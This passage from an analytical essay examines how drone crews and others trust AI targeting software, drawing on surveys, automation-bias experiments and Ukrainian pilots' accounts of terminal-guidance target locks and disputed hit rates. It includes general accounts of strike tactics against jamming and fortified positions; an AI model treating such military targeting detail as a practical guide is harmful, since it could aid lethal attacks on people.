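All three groups were more comfortable with machines that search than with machines that decide to fire. This is good evidence that the distinction matters to people with very different jobs, and some reason to expect that it matters to drone pilots. There is much less evidence on machines that recommend targets. Of the groups in the table, only the public rated this function separately, yet it is the one most likely to change a Reaper crew's work while leaving the crew in the loop. An officer who trusts AI to collect intelligence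 may not want it to propose whom to kill, particularly if the crew has only a minute to check.

None of the surveys asked about detection and identification separately. A survey of drone crews would need to do so, and to ask how long the pilot has to check the machine's output.

Pilots might well want less autonomy if they expected to take the blame for decisions they had not made, but the surveys of officers and cadets also did not test this. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) asked the American public how much they blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians, and varied the machine's autonomy to see whether the blame changed.

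### Why drone crews might answer differently

Someone filling in a survey has time to think and faces no consequences for a wrong answer. Lushenko acknowledges that his scenarios did not reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a crisis. A pilot who says she would never let software choose a target might accept its choice when she is tired and troops are under fire. Surveys could also overstate support, since a cadet who imagines a robot that works may lose interest after seeing drones break repeatedly. Experiments that record how people respond to a machine's advice can test this better than surveys can.

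Experience of flying a drone could also change the answers. Many of the war-college officers had been in combat and made decisions about drones, according to Lushenko, but that is different from watching a man for days and then guiding a missile to him. The cadets had even less relevant experience. *Evolving towards military innovation*, a study of Australian Army officers, found that their attitudes to automation came from shared experience of the army's existing digital systems. If drone pilots form their attitudes in the same way, a crew used to unreliable ground stations might expect new software to be unreliable too.

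Experience may not make pilots more favourable. Macdonald and Schneider found no significant effect of drone experience among ground controllers, although their survey could easily have missed one. Experience might also make pilots more selective, so that they welcome software for a task they find tedious but reject it for one they know is difficult, and an average score for trust in "AI" would not show this.

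Finally, the officers, cadets and soldiers all answered as members of a hierarchy, which may have influenced what they said. Cadets hope for good careers, and officers know that their leaders want more AI and that official policy calls for human judgement over force. An officer who wants to give the approved answer could praise the technology and insist on human oversight, which is much like what Lushenko found. In the Army's mock combat, soldiers gave feedback to the people developing and choosing the equipment. The Australian Department of Defence funded a related study by Galliott and Wyatt. This funding could have affected what cadets were prepared to write, though it doesn't make their answers false.

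Lushenko reduced this pressure by removing details that could identify the officers and by varying nine features at once, which let an officer give a low rating without revealing which feature had caused it. Respondents are less protected when asked directly about refusing to deploy. Some of the crew members Campo interviewed had tried to hide from their commanders that they had avoided a strike, so a survey of drone crews would need to keep the answers from anyone who decides their next posting.

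## Experiments on trusting a machine too much or too little

Psychologists can measure reliance on a machine by asking people to make a decision, showing them the machine's advice and counting how often they change their answer. This measured reliance can differ from the trust the same people report in a questionnaire. Most participants in this research have been students, cadets or members of the public. One experiment used fighter pilots, but only 13, and none of the main experiments used Reaper crews or FPV pilots.

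### When following advice is a mistake

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Trusting a machine too much or too little can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003. Faults in the automated tracking and identification systems, along with a habit of leaving the missiles on automatic, contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of too little trust. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft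 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

An experiment that only counts changed answers can't distinguish good reliance from bad. Suppose a person has to say whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. If she and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the chance that she is right before she hears the advice, and *a* the chance that the machine is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

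a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

With p = 0.7 and a = 0.9, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent, so she should usually defer to the machine. If the machine is no better than a coin toss, this drops to 30 percent and she should keep her answer. To rely on the machine sensibly, she needs to know roughly how accurate both she and the machine are.

Webb and Hunt (2026) point out in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that two people with the same score on a trust questionnaire may not mean the same thing, because people picture robots differently and define the same words in different ways. The two researchers have also studied how closely a person's movements match the timing of a robot's, as a sign of trust that a computer could track during a mission. Reaper crews sit still, so for them a better sign would be how often they accept, check or reject the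 software's suggestions.

In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten experienced civilian drone operators videos of six or 12 drones delivering parcels. For each of five tasks, the operators chose a number from 0 (do it by hand) to 100 (leave it to automation). They averaged 84 for both the departure and the return flight but only 66 for the delivery itself, which was not significantly different from the neutral 50. Operators who said they trusted automation more also wanted more of it for these three tasks, while their workload made no significant difference to their preferences for any of the five. The study measured both trust and preference by asking the operators, who never had to rely on automation themselves.

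### A robot that advised at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people random advice during a simulated drone mission. The 135 participants in their first experiment were not drone crews, and the task needed no military experience. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which one it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right.

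Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent of cases. They did this even though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

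The published figures imply that, if participants started with the same 72.1 percent accuracy in the cases where the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They evidently had some sense of when they were wrong. But they started with many more correct answers than wrong ones, so in every 100 disagreements they gave up about 38 correct answers and corrected only about 20 wrong ones.

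When a robot that answers at random disagrees with someone who is right 72 percent of the time, the robot is right in only 28 percent of cases. Participants would therefore have done best to ignore it, but they couldn't know that. Someone who assumed that the robot was right 80 percent of the time would have put its chance of being right in a disagreement at 61 percent, and would have had good reason to give way. The mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also gave way more often, which fits this explanation.

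Participants couldn't look at the symbol again. A Reaper crew can often keep the camera on a target while they check the software's claim, so the participants were in a position closer to that of an FPV pilot whose video has just broken up.

People who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident in their first answer (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66). Their confidence was still 48 after the change, so they followed the robot without being convinced by it. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 percent more confident, although its agreement was just as random. A program that gives random advice can therefore do harm even when it agrees with a pilot, because its agreement makes a doubtful identification feel confirmed.

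People describe their own behaviour differently. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants got advice from a robot or from a human. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another thought the robot "useful for intel" but not for advice. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But someone swayed by the advice could give the same reasons, so these comments are weak evidence that the robot had no influence. Participants in the two studies also made different kinds of judgement. Whether a picture shows enemies is a question of fact, and a person may defer to a machine on facts while refusing its moral advice.

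### Experience with AI and reliance on it

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in final form in 2024, was far larger. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

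Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise with a little background in the subject and then fall as people learned its limits. They estimated how likely people with different backgrounds were to change their answer after advice from AI:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about it | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
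| Experience of programming or using it | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the rates measure switching, not automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5. Most could hardly do the task, so they lost little by following any adviser.

The evidence is better for people who scored below 60 percent during practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50 percent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. It isn't obvious why knowing about AI would help someone recognise a wing tip, and people who know more about AI may just be more careful. A Reaper pilot's thousands of flying hours would not have counted towards the index.

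In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 percent. The two groups reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have expected both groups to rely on AI about equally.

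The cadets were more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting and beneficial, but they also worried more about its dangers and were much less likely to think it more accurate than people. These opinions partly cancel out in an average trust score. The opinion about accuracy was probably the most useful for predicting what a cadet would do with advice.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The advice was right about half the time because the researchers had randomised whether it was correct. When it disagreed with a typical cadet, it would therefore have been right about 23 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a typical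 civilian, so switching would have reduced the cadets' accuracy far more. Skill at recognising aircraft could explain much of the gap in trust, and so could the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became widespread.

### Fighter pilots and one faulty drone

Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a test of the pull-down effect, in which one unreliable machine lowers trust in the others. Psychologists had previously studied the effect only in laboratories, not with military operators doing realistic work. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues had thirteen serving and retired fighter pilots, with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each fly six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one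 drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six missions, one drone was unreliable.

The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other drones, but it did increase their workload. Pilots who trusted a drone more reported a lower workload. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that the study needed repeating with other people and tasks.

With 13 pilots, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Having each pilot rate drones repeatedly helps somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate pull-down effect.

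The pilots were also looking for errors they could see and attribute to a particular drone. But a drone that misidentifies a farmer as a fighter may appear to be working perfectly. If the pilot learns of the mistake only after the strike, she has little basis for judging which other drones would have made it too, so a pull-down effect, in which she trusts all of them less, might be good judgement.

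### Test pilots with a hand on the switch

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in software that flew a real aircraft. Between 2021 and 2023, testers in Canada collected over 200 hours of data from a two-seat light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. It carried no weapons, and Ribbit, the company behind the software, intended it for uses such as delivering freight and food to remote places. Two test pilots and three engineers later watched recordings of the flights and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. A pilot would take over when the trust needed exceeded the actual trust.

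The required level of trust was low while taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. At take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch to disconnect the software. A sudden drop of the nose just after take-off caused distrust even if it was safe. In cruise, the software flew more smoothly and held its course more precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew.

The pilots did not always defer to the software, even though they knew it had finer control. To measure the aircraft's stability, the testers had to rock it with repeated control movements. The pilots accepted bigger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was. This looks like algorithm aversion among people who knew the machine well.

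A pilot who took over did not always distrust the software. The software taxied more gently than a human pilot would, and a test pilot sometimes drove by hand when taxiing wasn't the point of the test. Wang and colleagues describe this as impatience raising the required level of trust, but a simpler reading is that the pilot trusted the software and was in a hurry.

The ratings also can't show that trust predicted what the pilot did, because the five people worked them out afterwards, partly from signs such as when the pilot had disconnected the software. Some of the distrust came from acceleration, vibration and movement, which a Reaper pilot in Nevada doesn't feel. That pilot might find it easier to leave a landing to software, but might also miss the first sign that something is wrong.

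### Waiting for consent or acting unless stopped

Engineers have long compared two ways of supervising a machine: management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it. In strikes, the first puts a human "in the loop" and the second "on the loop."

In *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, Reynolds (2009) summarises two early drone studies by Ruff and colleagues. In 2002 they found that requiring the operator's consent produced more efficient missions and a better understanding of the situation. In 2004 they found that letting the machine act by exception, meaning unless the operator objected, led to more work and poorer performance. Although a machine acting by exception needs no approval, the operator still has to check what it is about to do, and must do so before it acts.

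Reynolds tested both designs on 24 students at an American aeronautical university: eight student pilots, eight trainee air traffic controllers and eight students of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. A simulated drone flew a set route and took 15 pictures of ground vehicles. Software that was 80 percent reliable put a red box around the vehicles it classified as threats, and the student corrected its mistakes while also handling intruding aircraft and warning lights. Under consent, the software waited for the student to respond to each picture. Under exception, it processed a picture by itself after 15 seconds unless the student acted first or pressed a hold button.

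Accuracy was 95.5 percent under consent and 95.6 percent under exception, and workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly. But students averaged only 3.5 seconds per picture under consent and 3.7 under exception. They typically finished with about 11 seconds to spare, so the deadline can rarely have mattered, and the two designs were nearly the same in practice. Threats were also a different colour from other vehicles, which made the software's mistakes easy to see.

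The designs differ when the operator runs out of time. If a busier student had checked only half the pictures, with the same 95.5 percent accuracy, and the software had processed the rest with 80 percent accuracy, overall accuracy under exception would have fallen to about 88 percent. Under consent, the unchecked pictures would have stayed in the queue. An air force would have to decide whether a missed target is worse than a strike nobody has checked.

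Reynolds cites a 1998 study in which airline pilots preferred automation that acted only with their consent, but shifted towards management by exception, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it, when workload was high, the task was complex or time was short. If drone pilots are similar, those who insist in a survey on approving every strike may welcome a veto system in a busy battle, when they would have the least time to use the veto.

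### Approving targets unread

An invented example shows why it matters whether reviewers check what software flags. The software searches drone video of 20,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. It flags 95 percent of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the 19,000 civilian ones, which makes 950 correct flags and 950 wrong ones. Half the flags are wrong because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, as in the example of the fighters in a market.

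A reviewer checks every flag, approving 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. A second reviewer judges vehicles equally well but approves 60 percent of the flags without checking them and checks the rest.

| Stage | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share that is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 950 | 950 | 50% |
| Approved by the reviewer who checks everything | 855 | 190 | 82% |
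| Approved by the reviewer who skips 60 percent | 912 | 646 | 59% |

The second reviewer approves 57 more military vehicles than the first, but also 456 more civilian ones, or eight for each extra military vehicle. A commander who counts only approved targets would see the total rise from 1,045 to 1,558 and might think the second reviewer was doing better. Both reviewers are in the loop, and no one could use a log of approvals alone to tell them apart.

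The same habit could do little visible harm on a road near the front where half the vehicles are military. There, 95 percent of the software's flags would be correct, and leaving 60 percent of them unchecked would reduce the share of military vehicles among approved targets only from about 99 to 96 percent. A reviewer who picked up the habit there and then moved to a road with mostly civilian traffic would have no warning that it had become dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

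The reviewer's 20 percent error rate is also optimistic if the software and the reviewer make the same mistakes. A farm lorry with a canvas cover, for example, may look military to both. Information from another source, such as where the lorry came from, would help more than a second look at the same picture.

### Displays, training and feedback

Telling people how thoroughly a machine has been tested does change how much they rely on it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the description said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. Participants switched more often for the well-tested adviser, although the description made less difference to people with little trust in AI. The West Point cadets switched almost twice as often for it, at 8.5 percent compared with 4.6. The civilians of the same age hardly distinguished the two,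 at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The article gives lower rates here than for switching overall, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

The cadets sensibly relied more on the adviser described as well tested, but in the experiment it was right no more often than the other. A crew would have the same problem if its software had passed its tests in a desert and was now searching a forest. A display of the software's recent accuracy in similar conditions should be more useful than a certificate, though these experiments did not test such a display.

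Making the machine more humanlike did not help. Holbrook and colleagues compared a life-sized robot in the room with one projected on a screen and found no difference in how much people relied on them. In their second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike. All of the robots gave random advice, so the extra trust was misplaced. Lyons and colleagues gave the drones in their simulator different names and capabilities to see whether that would help pilots judge each one separately. It had no significant effect, perhaps because the missions gave pilots little reason to care about the differences.

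The evidence on explanations is mixed. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Webb and Hunt recommend briefing a team before a mission on how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They also cite an experiment in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy people thought it was. A briefing can evidently raise trust even if the machine is no better, so it is essential to cover where the machine may fail.

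Checking the machine takes attention that a pilot may need for something else. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to calibrate the pilot's attention and trust, while keeping workload low, in crewed fighters whose software does the manoeuvring.

Some of the clearest evidence for training comes from an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Participants in a flight simulation had several jobs, while automation monitored the engines. One group left the monitoring to the automation throughout, and others did it by hand for ten minutes in the middle. Afterwards, those who had monitored the engines by hand noticed significantly more of the automation's errors. A Reaper squadron could try something similar by having crews regularly search video without the software's flags. This would take time away from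 missions, but it would also show how many targets the crews find by themselves.

Feedback helps people judge their own ability. Horowitz and Kahn told participants after each practice round whether they had been right. Those with a perfect practice score later switched answers after AI advice only 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got everything wrong. The best scorers also paid more attention to whether the AI had been tested. But this feedback covered only the participants' own answers. To calibrate their trust in the machine, people also need to find out when its advice was right. In war they often can't, because the wreck of a civilian lorry, for example, may look much like that of a military one.

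An air force could avoid this problem by adding recorded clips with known answers to a reviewer's queue, without saying which clips were tests. It could then measure how many wrong flags each reviewer approves and whether that number rises late in a shift or when the queue is long. Telling reviewers their results soon afterwards would give them the feedback that Holbrook's participants never got.

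## What drone pilots in Ukraine say about machine targeting

Ukrainian drone pilots use targeting software in combat, and some have told journalists and researchers what they think of it. The software is new to most of them. According to CSIS, Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year. By the end of 2025, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules, The New York Times reported in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). Even then, pilots steered most drones by hand all the way to the target.

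### Why pilots let go of the controls

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. Jammers overwhelm both signals with radio noise. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the link often fails in the last seconds of an attack. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal.

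A pilot can keep control of a drone despite jamming if it trails a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Robert Brovdi, who then commanded the drone regiment Madyar's Birds, called the cable a "moderately intelligent step" in Ukrinform's *Drones to independently identify targets due to AI*, an interview from around the end of 2024. The cables ran for 10 to 15 kilometres or more, and the pilot could work from a better-protected place, but every drone still needed a pilot.

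Pilots are scarce. Russia is usually estimated to have roughly three times Ukraine's manpower, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. At common distances, more than 20 minutes can pass between a drone's launch and its final approach, and a pilot normally flies one drone at a time, so a crew working at that pace makes fewer than three attacks an hour, however many drones it has. Russia's Rubicon drone centre has also made killing pilots a priority, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Software that does the hardest part of the flying makes pilots easier to replace.

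### What happens after the lock

CSIS describes how a pilot operates the VGI-9, a widely used targeting system. The pilot enters a PIN, which prevents anyone who captures the drone from using the targeting function, and flies towards the target area by hand. If jamming gets heavy, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. From then on the software steers, though the pilot can still adjust the drone's course while the link lasts, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank. If the link fails, the software keeps steering the drone towards the target.

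A module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, works similarly. One algorithm follows the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. Simpler systems lock on to a patch of pixels, so they can lose a car that drives through shadow. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told The Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the vehicle through shadows and treelines.

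In 2025 a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, used a target lock against warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka, where they believed a Russian drone team was hiding. They serve in the Khartia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones, so Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, the link failed during the dive, and the Bumblebee hit an outside wall. According to The New York Times, it was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone. Lipa said the Russian team would now change its location.

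Lipa had given up the steering, and once the link failed he could no longer abort. But he and Bober had chosen the building, checked it and decided when to attack.

The time a pilot may spend without control is growing, though. NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its modules could guide one over the last 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of a small multicopter, that is an increase from 13 seconds to just over a minute. A warehouse won't move in that time, but a person on foot can cover about 80 metres, enough to reach a parked vehicle that had nobody near it when the pilot locked on. When NORDA's test pilot, Janusz, chased a colleague's car with an unarmed drone, he took back control just before impact each time, which was possible because nobody was jamming him.

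### Pilots who rely on the lock and pilots who doubt it

"Mex", a 31-year-old pilot in the 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, told Reuters in November 2025 about hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). This is one pilot's judgement about one strike, but it is plausible because hills and jammers are more likely to break a drone's link to its pilot over 20 kilometres than over two.

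Mex also said that the software had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, it would adjust to the car. His wording is ambiguous, but he seems to mean that he marks roughly the right place from a distance and the software finds the vehicle. If so, the software does a little of the target selection as well as the steering. This hardly matters with one tank in an empty field, but if an army lorry and a civilian car are parked side by side, the software could pick the wrong one after the pilot has lost the picture.

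The Bumblebee does more of the searching. It draws green squares around possible targets, including soldiers on foot, often before the pilot has noticed them. A pilot who locks on to one of these squares makes the final choice, but from targets the software has picked out, so automation bias could affect the decision.

Serhii, a Bumblebee pilot and Khartia's chief technical consultant, said the Bumblebee was the best of the 15 drones with terminal guidance he had tested. "In the beginning it didn't fly without a professional pilot," he told The New York Times. "Now it can fly with a newbie." He described an attack on a howitzer in a bunker roofed with logs. One Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting and another broke through the roof. A standard FPV drone then flew in through the hole, and a third Bumblebee scattered small mines around the site. Serhii didn't explain why a standard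 drone was used to go inside, but that step probably needed the most precise steering.

Other pilots saw a use for software in the stage before an attack. Kara, who became a pilot after her brother-in-law died in the war, trained in 2025 with a system that launches several drones and gathers them near the target. In her exercise, five drones flew themselves to a waiting point, where pilots were to take over and attack by hand. She thought it made sense for one soldier to do more this way. Unlike Colonel Cluff's Reapers at Creech, Kara's drones could wait for a pilot until their batteries ran low.

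"Michael", who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, said in March 2025 that his unit had tried terminal guidance "a couple of times" with "quite inconclusive" results. Euromaidan Press repeated his comments in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. The guidance software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. He thought it could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

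Michael and Mex may both be right. Mex was attacking at a range where he could not have steered the drone all the way to the target, while Michael was comparing the software with a skilled pilot whose equipment works. The software may also have improved in the eight months between the two interviews. But improvement can't explain all of the disagreement, because a Khartia captain who brings new technology into the brigade was still critical in late 2025. He and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and limited, and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

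In 2026 an officer in Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that pilots had spotted. The developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but "it still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see," he said. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, by contrast, opens with praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away when the person at the screen may not see it. Software could be better than people at noticing small, distant shapes and worse at noticing a tank under branches, but testing this would require showing both the same footage.

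Much of what Ukrainians said about the software in 2026 came from people other than front-line pilots. "Jack", who programs drones for the National Guard, said that weapons able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely difficult to make reliable. That October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a test pilot for The Fourth Law, call sign "Professor", who locked a drone on to an old car and let go of the control stick. The software can fly the last 500 metres. A colleague, not Professor, told the reporter that Professor was "doing nothing".

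### The disputed hit rate

| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | Most small, cheap FPV missions | 10–15% |
| The same operators | Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Military and company interviewees, to CSIS | Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |
| Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law | One brigade, before and after using his products | 20%, then 80% |
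| Bumblebee sales pamphlet | Direct hits "via autonomous terminal guidance" | Over 70% |
| "Michael" | A skilled pilot with good, well-adjusted equipment | About 80% is possible |

Michael was answering developers who claimed that their drones hit 80 percent of the time and so beat human pilots. His own figure is well above what operators told CSIS about highly skilled pilots. "Horse", a lieutenant colonel who commanded a drone battalion in the 54th Brigade, gives him some support. In a 2024 Kyiv Post interview, *Lethal Drones Can Do Everything*, Horse said that one of his pilots hit every time, although the battalion lost up to 40 percent of its drones. He did not say how many attacks the record covered, and one exceptional pilot's record does not show how accurate other pilots are.

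The figures may also measure different things. Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones and jamming brings down 50 on the way. Pilots lock 45 of the remaining 50 onto targets, and 36 hit. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80 percent per lock, while the brigade's hit rate per launch is 36 percent. The Bumblebee pamphlet's wording suggests that its hit rate is per lock, but isn't clear enough to be sure.

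A hit can also mean several things. Operators told CSIS that they expect a drone with terminal guidance to land within a "reasonable impact radius". It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily in a spot where the strike can destroy the tank. Lipa's Bumblebee struck the building he had chosen, so a manufacturer could count the strike as a direct hit even if nobody was inside. A skilled pilot who steers into the thin armour at the back of a turret also scores one hit, though that hit is more likely to destroy the tank.

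Differences between crews also make the comparison harder. Schmidt's operation seems to have picked some of Ukraine's best-run units to work with, and Serhii said that teams flew Bumblebees only on important missions. Good crews and careful planning would raise the hit rate regardless of the software, while the heavy jamming around important targets would lower it. A fair trial would randomly assign the same crews drones with or without the lock for similar targets.

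Even if the software only matched a good pilot, it would still be valuable. If the lock raised a beginner's hit rate from 15 to 70 percent, the beginner would need about one and a half drones per hit instead of nearly seven. An expert whose rate rose from 50 to 70 percent would need about one and a half instead of two. A commander with excellent pilots could reasonably see little benefit in the lock, while an army that constantly has to replace its pilots could want as many locks as it can get.

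### Why units keep a person in the attack

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the CSIS study, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that every branch of the military she had talked to said "we don’t trust technology yet". A drone could already find and attack a target by itself, using one chip to recognise targets and another to fly. Units wouldn't let such a drone act without a person able to stop it, because it made too many mistakes.

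In at least one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine. Bondar described keeping the decision with humans as a safety measure more than an ethical one. Ukraine "doesn’t put ethical questions as the first priority", she said, and it had no regulations limiting military AI.

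Ukrainian pilots already trust software to steer armed drones to the target, but Bondar heard that they distrust it to identify targets and decide whether to attack. Officers, cadets and the public made a similar distinction in surveys, but the units she spoke to had seen the software make the mistake they feared. Because she was summarising many conversations, her account doesn't show how many pilots shared this view or whether any disagreed.

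Friend and foe are hard to tell apart partly because the cameras are poor. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's huge store of drone footage came mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or even a soldier from a civilian. Better sensors would help, but The Fourth Law's whole vision module costs about $70, and few units would put an expensive thermal camera on a single-use drone.

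### Which objections would outlast better software

Most of the complaints so far are about performance. Developers can probably fix a target lock that fails against summer foliage, and more training footage should reduce the number of missed tanks. Cheaper chips and cameras would lower the cost. Misidentifying people will be harder to eliminate. A sharper picture might show a soldier's rifle or armband, but his own side may still need to know where its patrols are to be sure who he is.

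A Bumblebee test pilot told The New York Times, "We need to leave the final judgment to the human being." That sounds like a moral objection to ever letting a machine decide to kill, though he may have meant only that current machines aren't good enough. The Australian cadets' answers were ambiguous in the same way.

Yurii, a former doctor who commands an FPV platoon, had no patience with the subject. He thought AI-powered drones were inevitable and said that other countries worried about them "should have stopped the war early on". Azhnyuk argued to NPR that if Ukraine refused to let AI make defensive decisions, it would lose to an enemy whose systems decide in microseconds, and that nobody there could debate ethics after a defeat.

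Their argument is strongest when a person would react too slowly, such as when stopping a fast incoming drone. It is much weaker for a lorry parked behind the lines, because a pilot has time to check the target. It also depends on the machine doing the job better than a person, and the units Bondar interviewed kept people involved because it did not. If the software improves enough, military necessity will become a reason to remove the pilot, and pilots who object only to the software's mistakes will no longer have grounds to object.

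Brovdi has grown more worried as the software has improved. In the Ukrinform interview he expected drones to become "significantly more threatening" once AI could identify targets on a mass scale, which he thought was only a matter of time. By autumn 2026 he commanded all of the Unmanned Systems Forces. "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," he told The Daily Telegraph, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He was speaking of the current phase of development. A few months earlier, a Russian drone had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators believe it chose its own target. Brovdi expects the technology to spread and fears its effects, but he has not suggested that Ukraine should do without it.

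### How former pilots describe killing

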